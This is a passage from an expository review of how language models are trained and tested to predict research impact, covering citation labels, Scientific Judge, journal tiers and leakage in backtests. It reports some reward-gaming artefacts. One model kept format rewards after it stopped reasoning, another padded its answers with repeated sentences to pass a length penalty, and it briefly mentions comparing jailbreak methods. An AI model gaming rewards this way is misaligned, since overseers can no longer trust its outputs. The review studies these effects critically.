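citations. Here μ controls how soon the citations arrive, σ how long they keep coming, and λ the strength of the response. The function Φ climbs from 0 to 1 over time, and m is the average length of a reference list, which they set at 30. In the long run the total approaches 30(e^λ − 1), or about 52 citations when λ is 1 and 192 when λ is 2. They fitted the model to the first five years of physics papers from the 1960s, and 25 years later 93.5% of the papers were within the range it had predicted. That is less impressive than it sounds, since a wide range can be right without being of much use.

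In *Comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014), Wang, Mei and Hicks repeated the analysis and got a λ above 10 for 14.75% of papers, which is absurd because a λ of 10 implies more than 660,000 lifetime citations. They found that using the early citation count as the estimate worked better. The model's developers replied in *Response to comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014) that the errors came from overfitting, which standard methods prevent, and that their model beat the simple estimate with or without those methods.

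Reia and Fontanari later tested the model on their own sample, using the first ten years to predict the fiftieth. It did better than the alternatives on three of the four groups, but in the slowest group, which held many of the most cited papers, it was still off by about 40% on average. Wang, Song and Barabási acknowledge that the model can't anticipate a revival caused by outside events, such as the surge of citations to Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi's work on random graphs four decades after publication. They also observe that early and late citations correlate for most papers but not for the most highly cited ones. Labels based on early citations are therefore least reliable for these highly cited papers, which are the ones a judge of research most needs to get right.

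Some kinds of work also take longer to be recognized than others. *Bias against novelty in science* (2017) counts a paper as novel if its reference list combines journals that no earlier paper had combined. Novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited when citations were counted over a short period. According to the summary on VoxEU, highly novel papers overtook other papers from the fourth year after publication, while moderately novel ones took at least nine years. The extra citations came from outside the papers' own fields, and novel papers varied more in how well cited they became. A model trained on three-year citation labels would therefore learn to avoid novel papers that it would learn to seek if the labels covered ten years.

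The finding doesn't hold for every kind of recognition. In *Technological impact of biomedical research* (2020), novel papers received their first patent citation sooner than other papers did. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) calculated beauty coefficients for 852,919 papers twice, once from citations in papers and once from citations in patents. The two sets had a correlation of only 0.09, so whether a discovery counts as recognised late depends heavily on which of these citations are used.

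### Choosing a label

Citations are the usual label because they are cheap and cover every field, but there are plenty of others.

| Label | What it rewards | When it is available |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Work that later authors use, discuss or criticise | Within months, but often unstable for years |
| Citation speed | Quick uptake in a busy field | After one or two years |
| Awards | Work that a committee admires | Within months for best-paper prizes, often after decades for a Nobel Prize |
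| Review scores | Work that persuades a few referees | Before publication |
| Experts' later verdicts | Work that specialists still value | After about ten years for a conference's test-of-time award |
| Reuse in later methods | Tools, data and techniques that others can adopt | After one to several years |
| Benchmark results | Higher scores on an existing test | As soon as the experiment ends |
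| Authors' next steps | Agreement with the people closest to the project | On publication for stated plans, a year or more later for actual work |

TastyBench, a small benchmark from December 2025, uses citation speed as its label. It ranks 38 papers from early 2024 on training language models to reason by the slope of a straight line fitted to each paper's accumulating citations over 15 months. A language model reduced each abstract to its core idea, without the results, and judge models then compared the ideas in pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at predicting the ranking. When Gemini could read each paper's introduction and methods, which often hint at how well the idea worked, its ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the citation ranking. With only 38 papers and no human scores for comparison, these results are weak evidence about the models.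 The label has a more basic problem, since paper A gathers citations eight times as fast as paper B in the first year.

*Proof of Time* keeps evidence and outcomes apart in paired snapshots and uses four kinds of label. Models predict which of four papers from the same conference and year will get the most citations, which award tier a paper reached, what professors will work on next, and how well AI systems will score on standard benchmarks. The labels date from November 2025, only ten months after the usual cutoff. The horizon has to be this short when the training cutoff is recent. Papers from the later of the two conferences, held at the end of July, had only three or four months after the event to collect citations, though some were online earlier.

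The four tasks call for different skills. Letting a model search the old records with software tools raised its accuracy by about 60 percentage points on questions about professors and about 10 on citations. It barely helped with awards, where the best model placed 34% of the later papers in the right tier, compared with 25% expected from guessing at random among the four tiers. *Proof of Time* attributes the weak award results to the noise and subjectivity of peer review. The professor questions are easier because people tend to continue what they were doing, but a model can predict what someone will work on next without knowing whether they should.

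Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *SCIIMPACT*, using about 216,000 pairs across 19 fields and seven labels: citations, awards, patent references, media attention, stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, and downloads of data sets and of AI models. In most cases the winner of a pair has at least twice the loser's count. They fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on all seven labels together. The fine-tuned model picked the winner in 84% of award pairs and 70% of citation pairs, but only 64% of patent pairs and 63% of GitHub star pairs.

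Awards may be easier to predict because a small committee has more consistent preferences than thousands of readers. Another possible explanation is memorization, since Nobel-winning papers are widely discussed in the models' training text, and the fine-tuned models got about 90% of Nobel pairs right, against 75% for best-paper awards. Zhu and colleagues accept that their benchmark is therefore not a pure test of forecasting.

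Review scores are available earliest and seem to be the least predictive of later importance. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, studied 36,113 submissions to ICLR, a leading AI conference, from 2017 to 2025. Huang scored papers by how far the research that followed them departed from the research they had built on. This measure had almost no correlation with review scores (0.005 at most), and accepted papers averaged about the same as rejected ones. The measure's limitations may partly explain this result. It uses only citations between ICLR submissions, and it ranked one Best Paper winner, on score-based generative models, in the bottom 30%. But reviewers also disagree with each other. Huang cites an experiment at another conference, NeurIPS, in which two committees reached different decisions on 25.9% of 166 submissions.

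Citation counts don't distinguish papers that later work built on from papers it mentioned in passing, so some developers try to measure reuse directly. *FAME* (Ding, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check whether each cited paper had inspired the one citing it, then used the verified links to map how ideas spread. Its label for importance, however, was the sum of the logarithms of four figures: citations, "influential" citations, GitHub stars and a score for attention in news and social media. Influential citations are also citations, so the sum counts some of the same recognition twice. The newest papers in the test, from November 2025, had also had only about half a year to collect citations, stars and attention.

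*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes* used benchmark results as its labels, which avoids most of the delay. Such labels give an idea no credit for opening up a problem that no benchmark measures.

### Asking what the authors would do next

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, use no impact labels. They argue that citation counts and journal decisions reflect visibility, prestige and social networks more than quality, and that the long wait for them makes it hard to keep the answers out of a model's training text. Their test gives a model a project's goal and its results so far, then asks which of two directions to pursue. One comes from the future work section of the project's own paper. The other comes from a similar paper, and a language model has checked that it is plausible and distinct. The set has 80 pairs, from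 19 machine-learning papers published between December 2025 and February 2026.

Each model saw every pair twice, with the options in both orders. The eight models chose the authors' direction both times in 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs, compared with 25% for random answers. They chose the other direction both times in 15.0% to 36.2% of pairs, and changed their answer with the order in the rest. Always picking the option whose wording was closer to the project description would have matched the authors 80% of the time, so the models weren't following that rule. The models often disagreed with the authors on the same pairs. For 24 pairs, at least four models chose the other direction both times. Many of those choices leaned towards scaling up a method or checking that it works more generally.

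Ten people tried 23 of the pairs and chose the authors' direction in 61.1% of their 95 answers. They saw each pair in only one order, so their baseline is 50% and their score isn't comparable with the models'. Trehan and Chopra call their measure author alignment instead of accuracy because the other direction could be better. A paper's future-work section is also a doubtful guide to its authors' priorities, since it may list what they'd like somebody else to do. The test quickly shows what models prefer, but it can't show whether acting on those preferences would lead to better research.

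### Popularity and worth

The main objection to training on any of the impact labels is that they teach a model to predict popularity. A famous laboratory's paper gets more readers, and so more citations, than the same paper from an unknown group. Wakefield's paper on the MMR vaccine was highly cited and false. A model trained on citation counts, or on journal tiers as some groups have tried, could learn to recognise fashionable topics and confident abstracts.

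An experiment by Li and Jacobson gives this some support. They had a language model write 32 research ideas and used their citation predictor to pick the best. Another language model then compared the picks with unselected ideas. The picks scored 0.82 points higher for significance on a ten-point scale, but no better for novelty or technical soundness. A language model's ratings are weak evidence of real quality, but the pattern fits a predictor that has learned what attracts attention. Zhu and colleagues worry that if funders adopt such predictors, researchers will choose topics and wording to score well.

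Careful pairing, starting with papers from the same field and year, may remove much of the effect of popularity from these labels. For awards, Zhu and colleagues go further by comparing a best-paper winner with another paper from the same venue, and a Nobel-winning paper with another by the same scientist, so that the scientist's fame can't explain the difference. Their citation pairs don't control for fame. Hiding authors' names doesn't fix this, because if well-known laboratories favour certain topics, a model can learn to reward those topics.

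Requiring several labels to agree also helps, as long as they go wrong for different reasons. Suppose three labels each identify the better paper of a pair 70% of the time, independently of one another. All three agree on 37% of pairs, and when they do, they are right about 93% of the time. But if all three just track the laboratory's fame, they are still right only 70% of the time when they agree. Real labels are somewhere in between. A well-known group's paper tends to get more citations, more GitHub stars and more news coverage, whereas patent citations and paper citations hardly agree on which work was recognized late.

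Zhu and colleagues offer some evidence that the labels complement each other. Qwen3-4B averaged 63.2% when they trained a separate copy for each label and 68.5% when they trained one copy on all of them. But the combined copy was also trained on several times as many examples, which may account for part of the gain. Keeping only the pairs on which labels agree discards slow and unconventional work whose reception was mixed.

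Neither remedy helps with sound work that was ignored, which is seldom included in the comparison. Both papers in a SCIIMPACT citation pair must have at least 10 citations, and TastyBench required 20. Even Ke and colleagues, who were looking for neglected papers, left out the 12.8 million of their 35.2 million that had no citations. Lowering the threshold would include these papers, but only as the lower-ranked ones, alongside papers that were wrong or repeated what everyone knew. Any of these labels would have put Mendel's paper among them in 1896, thirty years after he published it. Historians know that ranking would have been a mistake because three botanists rediscovered his results in 1900, but most ignored papers are never reexamined.

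Labels based on published work also leave out projects that nobody started, and they don't show what would have happened without the successful paper. If two groups are a month apart, the first may collect most of the citations for a result that the second was about to find anyway. A tester could learn something about neglected ideas by choosing some at random from the old literature and having researchers or AI agents try them. That would cost far more per label than looking up a citation count, and it would work only for ideas that a short experiment can settle.

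## Training a model on past outcomes

Training can begin once the old record is restored and each paper or pair of papers has a label. The main attempts so far differ in which labels they use and in whether the model learns to answer immediately or to write out its reasons first.

### From a label to a change in the weights

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Suppose the question about the Transformer paper and *One Model To Learn Them All* lists the Transformer paper as A, which is the right answer. The program takes the probability p that the model gives to A and calculates a loss of −ln p. The loss is 0.51 if the model gives A a 60% chance, 0.11 at 90%, and 2.30 at 10%. The program then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and moves on to the next question. Like the Brier score, this loss is lowest on average when the model's probability matches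 the true chance, so a user can treat the trained model's probabilities as forecasts.

Reinforcement learning suits a model that writes out its reasoning, because the historical record supplies the right answer but no reasoning to copy. Most of the studies below that use it rely on some version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, a grader gives each answer a reward r, and the program converts the rewards into scores called advantages:

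Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the reward is 1 for naming the right paper and 0 otherwise, and six of eight answers are right. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. The program makes the words of the right answers, including their reasoning, more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. If only two of the eight were right, each right answer would have an advantage of 1.73, so rare successes count for more. If all eight were right or all eight were wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

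A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one does not encourage honest probabilities. If A has a 60% chance of being right and B has 40%, a model earns 0.6 on average by always answering A, but only 0.52 by answering A six times in ten and B the rest. Training therefore pushes it to answer A every time, and the consistency of its answers no longer shows how sure it should be.

Direct preference optimisation takes a right and a wrong answer to the same question and widens the gap between their probabilities, compared with a frozen copy of the original model. It needs neither repeated answers nor a grader. Hamouni and Bagheri (2025), in *Predicting Scholarly Impact with Temporal Preference Alignment*, used this method on pairs of papers that a third paper had cited. The model picked the paper that would have more citations by 2022 up to 83% of the time, while the same kind of model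 trained as an ordinary classifier got only about 50% to 58%. Hamouni and Bagheri credit the difference to preference optimisation, but ordinary fine-tuning works well in other studies, so their classifier may just have trained badly. The task may also be easier than it looks, because they define the citation count as starting at each paper's publication, which gives older papers a head start, and the model is given the publication years.

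### Scientific Judge

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* describes a much larger attempt to train on citations. A team mostly at Fudan University in Shanghai built 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by subfield and date, from 2.1 million arXiv papers published up to the end of 2024. In each pair, one paper has at least eight more citations than the other, and the gap is at least 30% of the higher count. Physics accounts for 83% of the pairs.

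The resulting model, Scientific Judge, reads both papers' titles, abstracts and dates, reasons in writing, and predicts which paper has more citations. In one published example, it preferred a paper on a training algorithm to one on generating training data, reasoning that algorithms stay useful for longer. During training, it earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and GRPO compares eight answers per pair. To keep each update small, training gives an answer no further credit once it has become 25% more likely than when the model wrote it, and penalizes the model for drifting far from its starting point.

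The developers trained eight models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights from the Qwen and Llama families, which anyone can download. As in Trehan and Chopra's test, each model must pick the right paper in both orders of each pair, so random answers would score 25%.

The main test has 1,000 pairs of papers that do not appear in the training set. The papers in each pair differ by at least 32 citations and by at least half of the higher count, a wider gap than in training. Training raised the accuracy of the best version, built on Qwen3-30B, from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model without this training, scored 81.6%. It did better in computer science, by 87.5% to 83.5%, and worse in mathematics and physics. Each doubling of the number of training pairs raised accuracy by about the same amount.

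The smallest models gained the most, partly because of the scoring rule. Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 5.3% to 61.9%. A model that always names the first paper scores zero, so its initial 5.3% mostly reflects a strong preference for one position. The model improved in part by learning to ignore the order of the papers.

The developers also checked whether the judge had just learned to recognise well-known scientists or fashionable subjects. One test used 541 pairs in which both papers are linked to the same computer scientist and come from the same subfield and quarter. Another used 245 pairs with closely similar titles and abstracts. Training still added 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points for the two Qwen3 models, so the shared scientist's fame can't explain the whole gain. However, the papers in a pair can still have different co-authors, and topics that a text-matching program rates as similar can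 still differ.

Training on citations also improved predictions of other labels. The 30-billion-weight judge rose from 78.1% to 86.3% on pairs labelled by attention in news and social media, and from 76.8% to 88.5% on review scores from the ICLR conference. The review test is easy because each pair has one paper from the top tenth of its year's scores and one from the bottom tenth. Gains in unfamiliar fields were smaller. Training only on computer science raised accuracy in physics from 64.4% to 70.9%, while training on all fields in the training set raised it to 81.2%. The full version also improved from 65.0% to 70.6% on 160 pairs of preprints from biology, a field absent from the training set.

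### Testing the judge on papers from 2025

A test on later papers comes closer to prediction. The training papers end in 2024, and the judge scored 83.1% on 904 pairs from 2025, up from 71.7% before training. The developers counted citations on 22 July 2026, when the papers were between about seven and nineteen months old. In computer science and physics, the winner still needed at least 32 more citations than the loser, whereas the average AI paper in PreScience received fewer than six in its first year. The judge was therefore separating quick successes from ordinary papers. A paper that gathered citations slowly, like paper B in the earlier example, could easily have counted as a loser.

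Some of these papers might have been in Qwen3-30B's pretraining data, since Alibaba released the model on 30 July 2025. An appendix to *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* therefore restricts the test to the 194 pairs from September to December 2025. The judge got 81.4% of them right, up from 69.6% before training. It got 83.4% right on pairs from January to July, but with only 194 pairs in the later test the margin of error is more than five points, so there is no clear sign of a drop. However, the papers in the later test had less than eleven months to collect citations.

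The older Qwen2.5 models came out in September 2024, before any paper in the 2025 set, and most scored lower on that set than on the main test. After training, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 81.5% on the main test and 73.9% on the 2025 papers, and the 14- and 7-billion-parameter models dropped by similar amounts. Before training, the gaps were only two to four points. The models' pretraining data may have contained too little about topics that became popular in 2025, or it may have included papers from the main test, which would have raised their scores there.

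The training labels also seem too recent for a strict backtest. The developers collected papers up to 7 December 2025, and their prompt gives the date as 10 December 2025, which suggests the training citation counts date from around then. If so, the label for a 2024 paper includes citations made during most of 2025. The judge would then have learned which topics researchers cited in 2025 before it judged papers from that year.

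### Scientific Thinker

The same team used the judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, which reads the title and abstract of an existing paper and proposes a follow-up in the same form. There are no citations to count for a proposal that nobody has carried out. The model therefore writes eight proposals for the same paper, and a judge with four billion weights compares every possible pair, 28 in all. A proposal's reward is the share of its rivals that it beats:

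rᵢ = number of wins / (G − 1)

Here G is the number of proposals. With G = 8, a proposal that beats five of the other seven gets 5/7, or 0.71. GRPO then turns the rewards into advantages as before. Because each comparison has one winner and one loser, the eight rewards always average one half, even if all the proposals are poor. The reward depends only on which proposals the judge prefers, not on whether any is worth carrying out.

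The training used 4,000 highly cited papers from January to July 2025. To test the result, the developers had three language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, vote on which of two proposals would have more impact. The 30-billion-weight Thinker beat the same model before this training 81.5% of the time, and 83.0% on papers from later in 2025. It won 54.2% of the time on average against proposals by the three voting models, beating GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 but losing to Gemini 3 Pro.

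These wins are weak evidence that the ideas got better. The voters got the same instruction as the judge did in training, which was to say which of two papers has more citations. Thinker was therefore trained to win that comparison with one language model as the judge, then tested on the same comparison with three others. When the developers used the same small model without citation training as the judge, the resulting Thinker still won 73.0% of its comparisons with the untrained version. Most of the improvement therefore came from preferences that a general-purpose language model already had. Training the judge on citations added 8.5 points to the win rate, or 12.5 on the later papers.

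The developers support the method with a test in which the three voters together picked the more cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time. But real papers usually describe work that someone did, and their authors did not write them by trial and error to win a language model's vote. Thinker's abstracts can include results from experiments that nobody ran. One proposal describes a reinforcement learning method as having recovered correct answers that the model could not reach before, and mentions tests in mathematics, coding and science. Gemini 3 Pro chose it partly because it was "better-branded". The developers acknowledge that the votes may not reflect the ideas' real potential, and suggest carrying out some of the ideas.

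### Journal tiers in the social sciences

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, share Trehan and Chopra's objections to citations and instead rate each article by the tier of its journal. Experts sorted the journals in eight fields into four tiers: exceptional, strong, fair and limited.

This label records which articles editors and referees chose to accept, not what happened to those articles afterwards. An article in a top journal counts as exceptional even if nobody ever uses it, and an influential article in a minor journal counts as limited. A model could therefore predict the tiers perfectly and still be useless for identifying which research proved important.

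A language model first condensed each article into a pitch of 120 to 150 words, with instructions to leave out the journal, authors and results. The fine-tuned models learned to assign each pitch to one of the four tiers. For management, they trained on 4,479 pitches. The management test has 120 pitches from articles published after June 2025, with 30 in each tier, so random guessing would score 25%.

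| Judge of the management pitches | Share placed in the right tier |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B after fine-tuning | 59.2% |
| Majority vote of experts | 41.6% |
| Average individual expert | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 11 frontier models | 38.8% |
| Average of the 11 frontier models | 31.1% |

The experts were 48 journal editors and editorial board members, who each rated eight pitches. Their majority vote covers only the 89 pitches without a tie. The frontier models, among the most capable available in March 2026, received a rubric based on experts' criteria for novelty and usefulness.

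The four-tier format makes the fine-tuned models' lead look larger than it is. To do well, a judge has to know where the boundaries between tiers lie as well as which pitches are better. Six of the 11 frontier models never used the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches into a single tier. Gong and colleagues also tested models on pairs of pitches, where the boundaries don't matter. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 picked the higher-tier pitch 84.3% of the time, less than six points above the best frontier model, GPT-5.2, at 78.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.3%, and GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning scored 76.0%. The experts, too, agreed more about the order of the pitches than about their exact tiers.

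In the other fields, the best score ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. Part of this success may come from recognising the kind of article a journal prints. Some journals, such as *Psychological Bulletin* and the *Annual Review* series, mostly publish reviews, although Gong and colleagues also ran checks without them. They argue that if surface cues were enough, models without fine-tuning would also beat chance. But a model that has never seen the labels can't know which topics and styles go with which tier. Models trained on management averaged only 32% to 38% in the other seven fields, which suggests that they had mostly learned patterns specific to management journals. The pitches can also reveal results. One, about job applicants who list video gaming on their CVs, mentions "actual hiring biases".

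The fine-tuned models were right 94.6% of the time, on average across the eight fields, on the tenth of the pitches where they were most confident. An editor could use the models' confidence to sort submissions, with people reading the uncertain ones. But the models would need regular retraining. Qwen3-30B got 58.3% on the management test after training on recent articles but 46.7% after training on articles from 2015 to 2020. The version trained on older articles predicted about 50% too many exceptional pitches, which Gong and colleagues attribute to rising standards at top journals.

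### Predicting which AI method works better

Benchmark results are a narrower label than citations or journal tiers, but they depend much less on reputation. In the earliest of these studies, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained a system to predict which of two methods would win on most of the benchmarks used to compare them. Each pair comes from a single paper, so the methods ran under similar conditions, and covers at least three benchmarks. One pair might be two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules, and the winner is the one that succeeds more often.

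The system searches for earlier papers, summarises them, and gives the summaries and descriptions of both methods to GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on 6,000 pairs. Each of the 1,585 test pairs includes at least one idea published after 1 June 2024, which Wen and colleagues give as the end of GPT-4.1's training text. Students checked the test pairs against the original papers. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 51.9% to 77.0%. The same training raised the older GPT-3.5's accuracy only from 45.0% to 53.7%, perhaps because GPT-3.5 was a weaker model and its training text on AI research ended in 2021.

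For comparison, 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP) judged 45 of the test pairs, with five researchers judging each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Choosing the best researcher on each topic after seeing the results would have given 27 correct answers. The system beat the majority vote by seven pairs, which is too few to establish how much better it is.

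Authors usually report that their own new method wins, so a system could often be right just by picking the newer idea. Wen and colleagues found that their system's accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer or the older idea had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not mislead the system either. They then had a language model suggest hundreds of other shortcuts, such as favouring more specialised ideas, and tested 289 of them. The system's accuracy averaged 81.3% on pairs where the shortcut gave the right answer and 68.5% on pairs where it gave the wrong one. The system therefore seems to rely on these shortcuts to some extent, but they do not explain most of its accuracy.

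Published papers might still have reached the model in some form, so Wen and colleagues also tested their system on ideas that had never appeared online. These came from an earlier study in which NLP experts and an AI system proposed new ways of prompting language models, and researchers spent about 103 hours testing each one. Each comparison set a new idea against an existing method, and Wen and colleagues' system chose correctly in 21 of 33 (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least as well about one time in twelve. The paper does not report how often the new ideas won, so always choosing the new idea, or always the existing method, might have scored as high.

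In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) asked the more specific question of which of two ideas would score higher on a given benchmark. They collected 11,488 pairs from the public leaderboards of the now-closed website Papers with Code. As with Scientific Judge, a model had to choose correctly with the two ideas shown in both orders. On 869 test pairs, a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B scored 77.1% and GPT-5 scored 61.1%. The fine-tuned model was right on 71% of the pairs with the closest benchmark scores and about 85% of the rest.

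This result provides little evidence about forecasting, because Mule and colleagues put about 80% of the ideas from each period in the training set and the rest in the test set, rather than dividing their main data by date. The model had therefore learned from outcomes from the same years as the test ideas, often on the same benchmarks. A second test used 705 pairs from outside NLP, in areas such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, with results reported in 2024 or later. The fine-tuned model got 45.7% on these pairs, about the same as GPT-5.

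### Learning from labels or from written reasons

Gong et al., Wen et al. and Mule et al. each compared models trained to give only the answer with models trained to write reasons first.

| Test | Answer only | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues: management pitches | 59.2% | 40.3% |
| Wen and colleagues: pairs of AI methods | 77.0% | 48.0% |
| Mule and colleagues: main test | 77.1% | 71.4% |
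| Mule and colleagues: areas outside NLP | 45.7% | 49.1% |
| Mule and colleagues: pairs supplied by Wen and colleagues | 63.4% | 67.5% |

In the first two studies, learning the answer alone worked far better. Gong and colleagues explain this by tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words. They think a field's standards are spread over thousands of editorial decisions, and that a model can learn them more easily from examples than from arguments. They also found that long reasoning did not help GPT-5.5, which got 31.2% of pitches right across the eight fields with it and 32.3% without it.

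The training methods offer a simpler explanation. Wen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write its own reasons, then fine-tuned it on those that led to the right answer. This filter works well in mathematics, where a bad argument rarely leads to the right number, but with only two possible answers, a worthless argument leads to the right one half the time. GPT-4.1 was close to chance before fine-tuning, so many of the arguments that passed the filter were probably right by luck. A model trained on them learns to write plausible arguments that have little to do with the outcome.

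Gong and colleagues used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for the right tier, 0.3 for a neighbouring tier and 0 for anything further away. The model also got 0 if its reasoning pointed to a different tier from its answer. This reward favours cautious answers, although the test gives no credit for near misses. If all four tiers are equally likely, naming one of the two middle tiers earns 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.40 on average, while naming the top or bottom tier earns only 0.325. The reasoning models also started from different versions of Qwen3. Their score is an average over eight sampled answers, whereas the other models were scored on their single most probable answer. Some of the 19-point gap may come from these differences.

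Reinforcement learning also provides less information than supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning directly raises the probability of the right answer, but a reward is one number for a whole response, which may contain hundreds of words that had no effect on the choice.

Mule and colleagues offer the best evidence on whether the reasons themselves matter, because they read what their models wrote. They gave 3 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, and added or subtracted up to 1 point for format. One model stopped giving reasons partway through training but still earned the format points. When the team penalised responses shorter than 600 characters, the model repeated the same three or four sentences. The model in the table gradually shortened its reasons, often to superficial remarks such as that one idea was more recent, even when the descriptions contained no dates.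 It still beat the answer-only model on both outside tests, so good arguments can't explain its advantage. A possible explanation is that reinforcement learning disturbed the model's general knowledge less than supervised fine-tuning did. Another version, which kept writing coherent reasons, scored 61.8% on the pairs from Wen and colleagues, slightly below the answer-only model.

Scientific Judge shows that a model that writes out its reasons can learn a great deal from a reward of 1 or 0. But *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* reports no version trained to give only the answer, so it is unclear whether writing the reasons helped.

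These results probably mean that the models mostly learn associations between how an idea is described and what usually happened to similar ideas. An experienced researcher's hunches may work in much the same way, and a model's predictions can be useful if they are right often enough. But a funding panel should not treat the reasons a model writes as an explanation of its choice. A tester could check whether a reason affects the choice by rewriting the description so that the reason no longer applies, then running the model again. For example, if Scientific Judge chooses a paper because its method is general, it should be less likely to choose that paper once the abstract limits the method to a single task.

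## When the model already knows the outcome

Date filters and archives control what a judge can look up during a test, but they don't affect what it learned in pretraining. If it already learned the outcome, the third premise fails, and a high score may reflect memory instead of judgment.

### Remembering the answer and absorbing what followed

A 2026 model can answer the 2017 question about *Attention Is All You Need* and *One Model To Learn Them All* just by recognising the winner's title.

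The tester could hide the titles and describe one paper as a translation network built entirely from attention, a method for weighing how much each word matters to every other word. Even if the model doesn't recognise the paper, it has read about attention in many documents from after 2017 and learned that research on language grew enormously. Both facts favour the right answer, and nobody knew them in June 2017. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, call this evidence leakage, as opposed to answer leakage, where the model has memorised the outcome itself. Evidence leakage can also mislead. Single networks that handle many tasks later became normal, which might bias a model towards the losing paper.

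*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) calls a task future-invariant if a model would give the same answer whether its training text ended on the as-of date or ran to the present. Tasks that aren't future-invariant are vulnerable to hindsight. Copying a company's name out of a document is usually future-invariant. Rating the mood of a 2007 article about house prices is not, even though the article contains no later information. A model that has read about the 2008 crash may call the article negative, while a model trained only on text up to 2007 would call it optimistic. The paper counts judgments of what is "important" among the vulnerable tasks, and research judgment depends on such judgments.

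They also prove that nobody can determine how well a model forecasts from its answers about outcomes it has seen. The model may answer correctly because it forecasts well or because it remembers the outcome, and it may answer incorrectly because it forecasts poorly or because it is role-playing someone who doesn't know. Failing to get the model to recall an outcome is weak evidence that it doesn't remember it, since a differently worded question might succeed.

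In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) estimate how likely a model is to remember a particular outcome. They give Llama-3.3-70B a company's name, its stock ticker and a date, and ask whether the share price went up or down that day, with "unknown" as a third option. Their measure, lookahead propensity, is the total probability the model gives to "up" and "down". On 28 July 2020 Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. Given only the name, ticker and date, the model gives "up" a probability of about 99.99%. Average propensity is well above zero for the years before the model's December 2023 training cutoff, then drops almost to zero.

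They then checked whether this memory affects the model's forecasts from news headlines. When the model rated a headline one step more favorably, this was associated with a 0.21% higher return the next day. This effect was about 32% larger where lookahead propensity was one standard deviation higher. The corresponding increase for forecasts of companies' investment spending was about 12%. The pattern disappeared for dates after the cutoff, as expected if memory caused it, but propensity was so close to zero for those dates that there was little variation to test.

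A tester could adapt the query to research by giving a model a paper's title and year and asking whether the paper became one of the most cited tenth in its field, with "unknown" as an option. If a judge's accuracy rises with how often the model answers instead of choosing "unknown", memory is probably helping. But a title reveals more than a stock ticker, so some correct answers would be guesses based on the title.

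Guesses can look like memory even when the query contains only a date. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) asked models whether US economic growth in a given quarter was above or below 2%. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a strong quarter above a weak one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. Models whose training ended before most of the quarters still scored as high as 0.64, because some eras have mostly strong growth and a model can lean the right way by luck. Six of seven modern models beat a combined baseline built from these early-cutoff models, which is a fairer comparison than random guessing. They could not show that this memory improved growth forecasts. Their test could reliably detect only improvements of at least 8.8% to 13.1%, and the estimated differences were a few percent.

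### Why a before-and-after check fails

The usual test for leakage compares a model's scores on questions that resolved before its training cutoff with its scores on later ones. A drop after the cutoff supposedly reveals memorisation. Zhang and Stadie tried this test on five leading models, using only questions from the public benchmark ForecastBench that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the models could have memorised the answers. They split each model's questions at the median resolution date and measured how far its Brier score beat that of human forecasters. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half, by as much as 0.061, so the test would have wrongly flagged them for memorisation.

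The check fails because a backtest score mixes skill, recency and leakage. The tester wants to measure skill. Recency is legitimate knowledge of the world that grows stale, so a model whose training ended in August has more useful information for a question about October than for one about the following June. Leakage is information about the outcome itself. Recency and leakage both depend on the training cutoff, and both raise a model's score on older questions.

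Scores alone can't separate them. Suppose a model's average squared error is 0.15 before the cutoff and 0.20 after it. The observed error before the cutoff equals the error that the model would have made honestly, minus whatever leakage saved it:

observed error = honest error − leakage

The honest error might be 0.15 with no leakage, 0.20 with leakage of 0.05, or in principle anything up to 1, the largest possible squared error. Zhang and Stadie prove that every value in this range is consistent with the scores. Adding questions doesn't narrow the range, because more data estimates the observed 0.15 more precisely without showing how much of the honest error leakage removed. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out leakage either, because the older questions may have been harder for the model, with leakage making up the difference.

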